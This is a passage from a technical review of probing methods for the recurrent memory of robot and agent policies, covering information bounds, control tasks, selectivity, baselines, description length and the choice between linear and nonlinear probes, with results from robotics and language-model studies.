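| 0.25 | 67% | 0.21 bits |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.50 bits |
| 0.75 | 83% | 1.00 bit |
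| 0.949 | 93% | 2.15 bits |

The conversion is only approximate for real experiments, which usually draw parameters from a uniform distribution. Under it, the robot hand's best accuracy, 83 percent for block size, corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.75, and the quadrotor probe would get about 93 percent on a two-way choice. The conversion also shows how much information a two-way choice leaves out. The 0.28 bits calculated in the first section, for a probe that is right 80 percent of the time, cover only whether the parameter is large or small. A memory that supports such a probe typically also contains some information about how large the parameter is.

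### Following the score through an episode

Information about a parameter has to come from interaction, so the probe's score should start at chance and rise. The quadrotor policy's memory starts as 16 zeros, so a linear probe makes the same initial prediction for every drone. If a probe beats chance at the first step, something in the set-up reveals the parameter. For example, a simulator might place larger cubes higher above the palm.

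Akkaya and colleagues saved the hand policy's memory at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120 (0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds) and trained a separate probe for each time. At the first step, accuracy was close to random guessing. Accuracy later passed 80 percent for cube size but stayed at 50 to 60 percent for mass. Eschmann and colleagues plotted the quadrotor probe's estimate while a simulated drone recovered from a start 2 metres off target in both horizontal directions and tipped back by 90 degrees. The estimate quickly entered the right range and then kept improving.

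The robot hand's memory gained most of its information about cube size within five seconds. Akkaya and colleagues divided the range of sizes into 8 equal bins, each about 2 millimetres wide, and trained a probe to assign a probability to each. A uniform guess over 8 bins has 3 bits of entropy. The entropy of the probe's output fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, the same as for four equally likely bins. They note that this matches the time of the first cube flip, five to six seconds, after which flips get faster. As the previous section explained, part of that speed-up comes from the hand getting a better grip on the cube.

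The entropy of a probe's output measures how confident the probe is, and a probe can be confident and wrong. A safer estimate scores the probability that the probe gave to the correct bin. With H(θ) for the entropy of the parameter before any evidence and q(θ | h) for that probability,

I(h; θ) ≥ H(θ) − E[ −log₂ q(θ | h) ]

where the average runs over test environments. An overconfident probe loses on the right-hand side, because it pays heavily for each confident mistake.

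The team trained a separate probe for each time to produce the accuracy curve, but for the entropy curve they trained one probe on memory from 4.8 seconds and applied it at all times. Separate probes show how much a probe of that kind can extract at each moment, whatever form the information takes. Using a single probe tests whether the information keeps the same form over time, which is worth knowing before trying to edit it. If the single probe does badly at 1 second, the memory may hold little about the parameter at that point, or it may hold it in a different form.

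Runs that end early distort the late part of the curve, as they would the flip times in the previous section. If heavy cubes fall more often, most runs that reach step 120 have light cubes, and the narrower range of masses lowers R² even when the probe's errors are no larger. The remedy in both cases is to score only the environments whose runs lasted to the end.

Probe results are sometimes clearer when plotted against time from an event rather than time from the start of the episode. Pan and colleagues aligned their data on the moment the robot's foot hit the first step of a staircase, because the robot could not detect the stairs before then. At the collision, the slope reconstructed from the policy's internal state jumped to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The reconstructed slope overshot to more than 0.5 radians after 0.42 seconds, then moved back towards the true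 value once the robot had a foot on the first tread, one second after the collision. Averaging by time since the start of the episode would have blurred this sequence, because robots reach the stairs at different moments.

Akkaya and colleagues noticed that their robot hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck for a while on a difficult face rotation. They suggested that the memory, after several seconds of a nearly motionless cube, had lost information that matters for flips, but they did not quantify this. Probes aligned to the moment when the hand gets stuck would show whether information about, say, mass or size fades.

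### Reading importance into a score

A curve that rises from chance shows that the policy gathers and keeps information about the parameter. Several of these studies go further and treat the probe's score as a measure of how much the parameter matters to the policy.

The clearest case is the robot hand, where Akkaya and colleagues write that size may be easier to predict than mass because of the "relative importance of cube size and mass to policy performance". They explain the difference between tasks the same way, suggesting that knowing the mass matters more for the block because the policy tosses it around, while the Rubik's cube policy moves more deliberately. They hedge these statements with "may" and "hypothesize", but say they believe the other variations in accuracy also reflect importance.

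An equally plausible explanation is that the policy's observations reveal a cube's size more directly than its mass. Size determines where the fingers stop, and the policy observes the fingertips. Mass causes only small differences in motion, which are mixed with the effects of gravity and everything else the team randomized. Size would therefore be easier to decode than mass even if the policy ignored both.

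They also interpret the plateau at 2 bits as a sign that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally. But noisy measurements of the fingers and the cube would also produce a plateau, because they limit how much the history can reveal about size. To separate these explanations, one could measure how well size can be predicted from the full history of observations and actions. If that also levels off near 2 bits, the sensors are the limit. One could also train a policy that receives the true size, as in the previous section, and see whether it flips cubes faster. Their reset experiments wiped the whole memory, not just the information about size.

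Akkaya and colleagues also compared four policies for the block that had trained on increasingly varied environments. The average randomization range grew roughly threefold from the first policy to the last. The probe for block size, read at 4.8 seconds, scored 68, 75, 79 and 83 percent, in order from the least varied training to the most. They had predicted that scores would rise, because more varied training makes it more useful for a policy to identify its environment. But training time also grew, from 0.64 days for the first policy to 13.76 days for the third. And if the block sizes for each probe came from its own policy's range, the wider ranges also made classification easier, since fewer blocks were close to average. Testing all four policies on the same range of sizes would rule this out.

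Eschmann and colleagues conclude from their probe only that training led to "emergent implicit system identification", meaning that the policy learned to estimate its drone's properties without being instructed to. The probe directly supports this. Their training method also gives a reason to expect that the policy uses the estimate. The policy learned by matching the motor commands of 1,000 specialists, each adapted to one drone. Where two specialists respond differently to the same observation, the policy can match both only if its memory distinguishes the two drones. But the motor commands might not depend on the direction the probe found, and Eschmann and colleagues did not test this by changing the 16 numbers in the policy's memory.

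Some of the real drones bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the policy relies on changes in velocity to estimate properties such as thrust-to-weight ratio. Probing the memory during the bobbing would show whether the estimate swings as well. Even if it does, the swings might not cause the bobbing, because delayed velocity readings can destabilize a controller that has no memory.

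In a study from 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues related information in the memory to performance across many networks. They trained small recurrent networks to predict future reward and to act on the predictions. They did not probe for a single parameter. They measured how much the memory revealed about the *belief*, the probability distribution over the hidden state of the environment that an ideal observer would compute from the same history. In theory, the belief is all that an agent needs from its history to act optimally. To estimate the information, they trained a further network T to tell matching pairs of memory and belief from shuffled pairs, which gives a lower bound (in natural units, with b for the belief):

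I(h; b) ≥ E_matching[ T ] − log E_shuffled[ exp(T) ]

During training, information about variables that mattered to the task rose together with the reward, while information about irrelevant variables fell, though much of it remained. In the maze from the first section, with a corridor 50 steps long, the correlation between information and reward was 0.82. In four other tasks it was between 0.53 and 0.60. No network with less than 5 bits of information achieved the maximum reward in that maze, and Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information about the belief.

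The structure of the maze makes this doubtful. The belief covers the sign (1 bit) and the agent's position (up to 5.67 bits). The best move is the same at every position in the corridor, so most of the information that accompanies a high reward doesn't affect the best action there. The position information is probably present because the networks had to predict discounted future reward, and the treasure is worth less the further away it is. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting future reward generally takes a richer summary of the history than acting optimally does. A memory can therefore contain several bits that the network needs for its predictions but that don't affect which way the agent moves.

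The walking policy of Pan and colleagues consists of an LSTM, a shared layer of 256 units, two further layers of 256 and 128 units, and the output. To follow the information from the memory towards the action, they fitted a linear probe with a penalty on large weights at each of the three layers after the LSTM, using separate environments for training and testing. The table shows the R² at the last of these layers, for the true values and for the values that the auxiliary network reconstructed.

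| Quantity | True value | Reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Forward speed and other linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Forward slope of the terrain | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Terrain heights around the robot | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The auxiliary network computes its reconstructions from the shared layer, so the right-hand column mostly shows how much of that layer's information remains two layers later. The left-hand column is better evidence about the terrain, which the robot can infer only from contact. Pan and colleagues emphasize that the information persisted in the last two layers even though the reconstruction didn't train them directly. But a wide layer can pass along information it doesn't use, because nothing in the training forces it to discard that information.

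Elsewhere they write that the smoothed terrain in the policy's internal state "retains sufficient coarse information to support locomotion". The robot does walk, and the information is present, but they give no experiment showing that the robot relies on this information to walk. When they retrained the policy without the reconstruction targets, it earned less reward and reached only easier terrain. This shows that the targets helped training, but not that the finished policy uses its estimate of the slope when it places a foot.

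The network's dimensions show how large the gap can be between what a probe can decode and what the policy uses. The policy's observation has 50 numbers. Eleven describe the body, the command and the gait, and the other 39 are three for each joint, so there are 13 joints to control. If the output is a plain matrix multiplication, as is usual, it turns the last layer's 128 numbers into 13. At least 115 of the 128 dimensions then have no effect on the current action, and because the last layer does not feed back into the memory, they have no effect on later actions either. A linear probe can use all 128. An experimenter with access to the weights can remove those 115 dimensions and fit the probe again. Whatever the probe can no longer predict was decodable from the last layer but had no influence on the robot.

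## Checking that the result reflects the policy and not the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can score well by memorizing them rather than by decoding what the policy's memory contains. Control tasks guard against this. A probe can also score well on information that any network would hold after receiving the same observations, whatever its training. To measure how much of the score is specific to the trained policy, researchers compare it with the scores of probes on other inputs.

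### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard method comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from these numbers, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

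Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows four of their probes.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

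The linear probe and the large one-hidden-layer probe do equally well on the real tags, but the large probe can also learn almost any arbitrary labelling, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped a lot and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

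Selectivity can also change how two parts of a network compare. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because it makes the word's identity easier to read, which helps the probe guess the word's part of speech.

### Random labels for environments

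To apply the method to a policy, the experimenter treats each environment as a word and each saved memory state as an occurrence of that word. The experimenter then shuffles the real labels among the environments, so that all states from one environment share a label and the label frequencies stay the same. Shuffling the labels of individual time steps would not work, because neighbouring states from one episode would then have unrelated labels. No probe could learn those labels, so the control score would stay at chance even if the probe was memorizing environments.

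In an example with invented numbers, there are 200 environments, half with slippery floors and half with rough ones, and 100 saved states from each. Details that persist in the memory, such as where the robot started, let a flexible probe recognize the environment 90 percent of the time. If the experimenter holds out a random fifth of the states, every environment also appears in the training data. The probe then gives the correct memorized label for 90 percent of the test states and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 percent, even if the memory contains nothing general about friction. The table compares such a memory with one that supports 80 percent accuracy on new floors.

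| Memory | Held-out data | Friction labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing general about friction | Random time steps | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Nothing general about friction | Whole environments | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Supports 80% on new floors | Random time steps | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| Supports 80% on new floors | Whole environments | 80% | 50% | 30 |

The two memories score 95 and 98 percent when random time steps are held out, but 50 and 80 percent when whole environments are held out, so the higher scores are not enough to conclude that both memories encode friction.

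Hewitt and Liang point out that control accuracy has a ceiling, because a probe cannot have memorized the label of a word it never met in training. With s for the share of test states whose environment also appears in the training data, and c for the accuracy of guessing, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s) · c

If the data are split by time step, every test state comes from an environment in the training data (s = 1), so a probe could reach 100 percent accuracy on random labels. If they are split by environment, no test state does (s = 0), and control accuracy falls to chance however powerful the probe is. With this second split, the control can detect overlap between the training and test environments, but not whether the probe is too powerful. If a probe scored 60 percent on random labels in a large test where guessing gives 50, at least a fifth of the test states would have to come from environments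 in the training data, perhaps because the simulator reused a random seed.

Random labels also show how far a score can stray from chance by luck. If the probe gives one answer per environment, a test set of 10,000 states from 20 environments yields only 20 independent predictions. A probe that guesses will get at least 13 of 20 right about 13 percent of the time, so 65 percent accuracy is weak evidence. Repeating the fit with many shuffles of the labels gives the range of scores that chance produces with that number of environments.

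Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) followed the same rule for language models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where they probed the internal states that models produce while writing out their reasoning. They split the data by question and never scored a probe on a chain of reasoning it had been trained on, because states from the same chain are strongly correlated.

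### Error reduction for continuous parameters

Friction and mass are continuous, so a probe for them has an error and not an accuracy. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a version of selectivity for this case. They predicted the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language models' representations of the names. For the control, they randomly permuted the target values, retrained the probe, and averaged the error over 10 permutations. Their measure is

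error reduction = 1 − (error on the real values) / (error on the permuted values)

A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that only matches the control scores 0. Probes with one hidden layer scored between 0.42 and 0.67 on city coordinates. A linear probe for country populations scored −0.24 on one set of word representations, so it did worse than the same probe trained on permuted values.

To train a control probe for an environment parameter, the experimenter permutes the parameter's values among environments. If the control probe learns to predict the average, its squared error equals the variance of the parameter, and error reduction equals the R² of the previous section. But a flexible control probe may instead memorize the permuted values and predict, for each new environment, the value of the most similar training environment. That prediction is in effect a random draw, so its expected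 squared error is twice the variance. A real probe no better than a constant answer would then show an error reduction of 0.5. Reporting R² next to error reduction reveals the problem, because the R² of such a probe would be 0.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses the same controls for all the networks it evaluates, which learn to predict how a simulated scene will change. For each physical variable, a control probe is trained to predict shuffled targets from the simulator's true state, and every network's error is divided by that probe's error. This puts all the networks on one scale, but it can't show whether memorizing is easier from one network's internal state than from another's, because the control probe isn't trained on those states.

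### Comparing the memory with the current observation

Even if a probe has memorized nothing, it may be decoding information that the policy did not have to store. The experimenter can check this by training the same kind of probe on other inputs.

| Probe's input | What it means if this probe does as well as one on the policy's memory |
|---|---|
| The current observation | The parameter shows in the present sensor readings |
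| A window of past observations and actions | The memory makes the parameter no easier to read than a plain record would |
| The memory of an untrained recurrent network | Training was not needed to store the parameter |
| The memory of a policy trained without randomization | Training across varied environments was not needed |

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses the current observation as a baseline. The paper studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Linear probes on the agent's memory predicted whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. On new levels, these probes did far better than identical probes trained on the raw board.

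They also varied the size of each probe's input. A probe on the memory with 160 weights, which used only the numbers for one square, did almost as well as one with 1,440 weights that also used the eight neighbouring squares. The probe on the raw board improved considerably with the larger input. This suggests that the agent had already computed the forecast and stored it at the relevant square, while a probe on the board had to compute it from the surrounding squares.

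A baseline on the current observation is most useful at moments when that observation does not determine the right action. *Chameleon* (2026) describes a memory for robot arms and tests it only at such moments. In one task, a shell game, a linear probe predicts the hidden variable on held-out episodes, first from the encoded current observation and then from the memory. Chance accuracy is one in three, but the test contains only 30 such moments, so a guessing probe's score would typically vary by about 9 percentage points either way.

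With o for the current observation, the chain rule for mutual information gives a formula for what the memory adds:

I(θ; h | o) = I(θ; h, o) − I(θ; o)

To estimate it, one trains a probe on the observation alone and another on the observation and memory together, then subtracts the second probe's average loss in bits from the first's. The estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) analyses a closely related estimate and shows that its error is the difference between how far each probe falls short of the best possible predictor for its inputs. The probe with more inputs is usually harder to train, so the estimate tends to be too low. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* reports an example of this problem in its comparison of BERT, a language model that reads words in context, with representations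 that ignore context. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only 5 of 11 languages, and the estimated gain for Turkish was −0.13 bits.

### Why the memory cannot hold more than the history

A window of raw history is the strictest of these baselines, because the memory has no other source of information about the parameter. Write H for all the observations and actions so far. The network computes its memory h from H by a fixed rule, so adding h to H tells us nothing new about θ. Therefore

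I(θ; H) = I(θ; H, h) = I(θ; h) + I(θ; H | h) ≥ I(θ; h)

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. This is the data processing inequality, which means that no computation on data can add information about where the data came from. Applying it here assumes that the memory starts in the same state in every environment.

Suppose the robot gets one reading of the friction at every time step, equal to the true value plus noise with the same variance as the friction itself. A probe on the current reading can reach an R² of at most 0.5, and a probe on twenty readings together can reach at most 20/21, or about 0.95. A probe on a memory that keeps a running average of the twenty readings can also reach 0.95, and no memory of those readings allows a higher R².

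If a probe on the memory beats a probe on the full history, the history probe may have had too little data or power to extract the parameter, since the memory should not contain more information than the history. Alternatively, the simulator may have leaked the parameter into the starting memory. If neither probe does well, the sensors may not reveal the parameter.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes from this inequality that if a language model gives every sentence a different representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Similarly, an untrained recurrent policy with random weights whose memory differed for every possible history would, in principle, hold everything the history reveals about friction. Trained and untrained memories would then differ only in how easily a probe with limited power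 and data can extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues, who wrote the paper, call for a rigorous definition of this ease of extraction but do not offer one.

The window also has to be long enough. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own position and heading, yet they reached the goal 95 percent of the time in houses they had never visited. When the researchers limited the memory to the last k observations, performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. A probe on the last 10 observations would be a weak baseline for such a memory, so beating it would mean little.

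### Untrained recurrent networks

Wijmans and colleagues also ran the comparison with an untrained network, and their design is a good model for other policies. They moved an LSTM with random weights along the trained agent's path, so that both networks received the same observations. They then trained a decoder on each network's memory to draw a floor plan of the walkable area within 2.5 metres of the path, and tested the decoders in new houses. The average overlap between the predicted and true plans (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 32.5 percent with the trained memory and 12.5 percent with the random one.

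If the untrained network had chosen its own actions, it would have taken a different path and collected different observations. The gap between the trained and untrained networks could then have come from those observations and not from how each network processed them. For a robot, the equivalent is to record the trained policy's observations and actions and feed them to the untrained network.

In their other test, they gave the memory to a second agent, trained to use such a memory, at the start of the same journey. It beat agents that started with an empty memory or with one from the random network by about 13 points of path efficiency, and the random network's memory was no better than an empty one. This shows that the trained memory contains information useful for navigation, but not how the original agent used that information, because a different network was using the memory.

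A linear probe of the same agents' memories detected whether the last action had led to a collision with 98 percent accuracy, which the researchers compare with 50 percent for random guessing. An untrained LSTM run on the same path would be a stricter baseline. A collision shows up as a forward move that barely changes the position, so even random weights may preserve much of the evidence for it.

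Akkaya and colleagues probed the memory of a robot hand's policy for cube size. They consider the presence of such information strong evidence that the policy learned to learn about its environment, because it never received the environment's parameters during training. But an untrained LSTM doesn't receive them either, so probing one would show how much of their probe's score came from training the policy.

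An untrained network can also score higher than a trained one. As the first section described, Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent agents lost information about irrelevant variables during training. If friction does not matter to a task, an untrained network's memory might encode it better than a trained one's, and a lower score after training would suggest that the policy had learned to ignore it.

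### The Cassie study

In 2020, Siekmann and colleagues trained ten recurrent policies with randomization and ten without for the two-legged robot Cassie, whose walking policies appeared in the first section. Each policy had two LSTM layers of 128 units. Randomization varied joint damping between 0.5 and 1.5 times its default and joint mass between 0.7 and 1.3 times. The forward-backward position of the pelvis's centre of mass varied most, from −25 to 6 centimetres, because the team suspected that its position on the real robot differed from that in simulation.

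The decoder estimated most parameters about as well from the memories of policies trained without randomization as from those trained with it. Without this comparison, its approximate estimates of mass and damping would have looked like evidence that the policies had learned these parameters by training in varied simulations.

The exception was the position of the pelvis's centre of mass.

| Training | Average error | Average percentage error |
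|---|---|---|
| With randomization | 1.77 mm | 30.8% |
| Without randomization | 2.99 mm | 62.4% |

Randomization cut the average decoding error by about 41 percent. Siekmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the position was useful to remember.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because the paper does not report how well a constant answer would do. On the published range, the best constant answer would be wrong by 7.75 centimetres on average, and the two decoders would remove about 98 and 96 percent of that error. But the reported percentage errors suggest that the range may be in millimetres, because an error of 1.77 millimetres can be 30.8 percent of the true value only if the true values were typically around 6 millimetres. In that case, the best constant answer would be wrong by 7.75 millimetres on average, and the decoders would remove 77 and 61 percent of the error. On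 either reading, the memory of a policy that had never encountered a shifted centre of mass contained most of the decodable information.

The two kinds of policy also behaved differently, which affects what a decoder can learn from them. Siekmann and colleagues tested both on ten sets of parameters drawn from the training ranges. The policies trained with randomization walked for the full 40 seconds on all ten, while those trained without it fell in less than two seconds, on average, on four of them. If the decoder's data came from similar simulations, many of the second group's memory states came from robots that were falling over or from the easier environments where they stayed up. The gap in decoding error may partly reflect these differences in movement. Feeding one policy's recorded observations to the other's network, as Wijmans and colleagues did, would remove the differences in movement.

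On the real robot, all ten recurrent policies trained with randomization walked for more than 40 seconds, compared with two of the ten trained without it. But a policy that merely tolerates a shifted centre of mass would also walk better, so this result doesn't show that the policies used an estimate of the shift. The team leaves for later work the question of how large the variation in training must be before a recurrent policy accounts for a parameter instead of merely tolerating it. One could repeat the decoding at several training ranges and look for the width at which a gap appears between the two kinds of policy.

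### Where control tasks mislead

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also criticizes control tasks. The ideal solver for Hewitt and Liang's random tags is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to want that. They would use the most accurate probe available, a position the next section discusses. Their objection matters less for environment parameters, because memorizing the training environments doesn't help when every test environment is new.

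*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tests a different kind of probe on the language model GPT-2. The probe is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the sentence, and GPT-2 itself produces the tag, instead of a separate classifier trained on its internal states. The paper compares this probe with two ordinary ones, and also runs all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has had no training on language.

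| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random-weight GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Selectivity ranks the prompting probe last because it is the most able to learn arbitrary tags, but the test on a random-weight model ranks it first. On that model, the prompting probe scored close to the 12.6 percent it would get by always giving the most common tag, so it learned almost nothing, while the other two probes learned a good deal.

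To explain the contradiction, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random-weight model. The prompting probe's score on random tags fell from 74.5 to 7.7 percent, and the other two probes' scores also dropped. If the control task measured only the probe's ability to learn, the scores should not have depended so much on which network the probe was reading. A trained GPT-2 makes words easy to tell apart, which helps a probe memorize.

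Control accuracy under a split by time step therefore depends on how well the policy's memory identifies the environment. A policy that tracks friction, mass and damping closely will have memory states that differ more between environments than a policy that ignores all three. The first policy could then have higher control accuracy, and so lower selectivity. Selectivity measured this way can help choose between probes for one policy, but it can rank two policies in the wrong order. Holding out whole environments avoids this problem because control accuracy is then at chance for both policies.

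### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much work a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose a sender has the memory states and their labels, and a receiver has only the memory states. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label. A good probe shortens the message because the receiver can predict most labels and needs only corrections. The receiver also needs the probe, so the bits needed to transmit it count toward the total.

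One of their two methods, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights. The other, the online code, needs no special kind of probe. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block, and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

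L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | memory states in block i + 1)

A probe that learns quickly from few examples gives a short code, even if a slower one eventually reaches the same accuracy.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the variational code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
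|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word representations without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbits | 267 kbits |
| First layer with context | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbits | 470 kbits |

On the layer without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. On the first layer with context, the variational method pruned the probe during training to 55 and 35 hidden units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

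Description length separates trained networks from untrained ones less sharply. For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer needed 209 kilobits with trained weights and 273 with random ones. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer needed slightly more bits with trained weights than with random ones under the variational code (56.8 against 54.3), but fewer under the online code.

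To use the online code for an environment parameter, one has to keep each environment within a single block and count one label for it. As an invented example, suppose 400 floors are equally likely to be slippery or rough, and the sender transmits their labels in blocks of 25, 25, 50, 100 and 200. For policy A, the code uses an average of 1 bit per label in the first block, then 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 212.5 bits. For policy B, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 260 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but friction was easier to learn from policy A's memory. If the labels were random, the expected total would be at least 400 bits, because the probe could not predict the label of a floor it had not been trained on. The total also depends on which environments come first, so it is sensible to average over several orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language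 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses description length to probe language models, averages over 10 random reshuffles.

### What no probe control can show

In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) distinguishes control tasks, which address a probe's capacity to memorize, from description length, which addresses the effort it needs. Truong's experiment on small networks learning arithmetic shows how decodable information can still fail in a later use. Fifteen measurements of a network's weights and internal state helped predict how it would react to a temporary change in its training. But when Truong used them to find networks from other training runs that would react alike, the 16.1 percent improvement over simpler measurements was not convincing, because a placebo that broke the link between the extra information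 and the networks did at least as well in 30 percent of trials.

*TTT in VLA Models* (2026), which covers robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into actions, recommends measuring what a probe can decode separately from how the memory affects decisions. To measure the effect on decisions, the experimenter holds the current image, the robot's state, the instruction and the random noise fixed, and gives the policy a memory from the correct history, a memory from an incorrect history, or the initial memory, which holds no history. The experimenter then compares which object the robot goes for in each case.

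No control on a probe can replace that step, because none of them involves the policy's actions. For example, two policies could have identical recurrent networks but different output layers. The first output layer responds to the direction in memory that carries friction. The second has zero weights along that direction, and the recurrent network never passes the information to other directions. If both policies receive the same recorded observations and actions, their memories will be identical at every step, and so will all probe scores, selectivities, baseline comparisons and description lengths, even though only the first policy acts on friction.

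## Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

Researchers disagree about how complex the probe should be. To find information the policy is more likely to use, some prefer a simple probe, usually a linear one, because the network's next layer could read the same information just as easily. To measure how much information the memory contains, others prefer the most accurate probe they can train, because a weak probe would underestimate it.

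### What each probe measures

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes the case for strong probes. As an earlier section showed, a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The error in that bound has an exact form:

I(h; θ) = H(θ) − E[ −log₂ q(θ | h) ] + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

Here q is the probe's distribution over parameter values, and p is the true distribution given the memory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far q is from p and is never negative. A more accurate probe has a smaller divergence, so restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. The team therefore trained 50 networks of different depths and widths for each estimate and kept the best.

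This procedure estimates how much information the memory contains. For a recurrent policy, this can be close to estimating how much information the history contains, because even an untrained memory may preserve nearly all of the history, as the previous section explained. The team concedes that simple probes may instead show whether the information is structured so that later parts of the network can easily use it.

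The original argument for linear probes, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) reconstruct it in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, is that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its last layer, which is itself linear. This argument covers only the representation that the last layer reads. For other layers, they propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation. If V is the set of functions that the component can compute, the information available to it is

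I_V(h → θ) = H_V(θ) − H_V(θ | h)

where H_V(θ | h) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve with the memory as input, and H_V(θ) is the lowest it can achieve without it. If V is flexible enough to contain the true distribution p, this equals the mutual information.

"The Architectural Bottleneck Principle" tested a probe with the same form as an attention head, the only part of the language models it studied that combines information from several words. The probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT. But none of BERT's own heads computed weights that closely resembled that structure. The heads could have extracted the information, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

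Several components of a recurrent policy read the memory, so following the principle means using several probes. A gate in an LSTM multiplies the hidden values and the current observation by matrices and passes the sum through a sigmoid function, so the matching probe is a logistic regression. The layers between the memory and the action are usually nonlinear. Pan and colleagues' stair-climbing policy has three such layers, so the matching probe would have the same three. A linear probe could miss information that these layers can extract.

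Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can show whether the policy uses the information. A linear probe can read a direction that the output weights ignore, as in the two policies at the end of the previous section. A network can also use information that a linear probe decodes poorly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They store each symbol as a vector whose direction identifies the symbol and whose magnitude gives its position. When a symbol occurs twice, the network stores both positions along a single line through the memory.

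Polynomial probes of low degree are an option between a linear probe and a large network. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start from the fact that the coordinates of a network's last hidden layer are partly arbitrary, since one can multiply the layer by an invertible matrix and adjust the output weights without changing the network's outputs. Such a change should not affect whether a parameter is decodable, so they require a class of probes to be stable under linear changes of coordinates and shifts, and to have a limited number of coefficients. They prove that, among classes in which the sum of two probes is also in the class, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet these requirements. Linear probes have degree one, so the next option is a quadratic probe.

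A full quadratic probe has 153 coefficients for a memory of 16 numbers but 525,825 for a memory of 1,024. Lee and Kondor therefore use a smaller version, which adds the product of two linear readings of the memory to a linear probe. On a language task that depended on the relation between two words, adding one such product made the probe 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to rank a positive example above a negative one.

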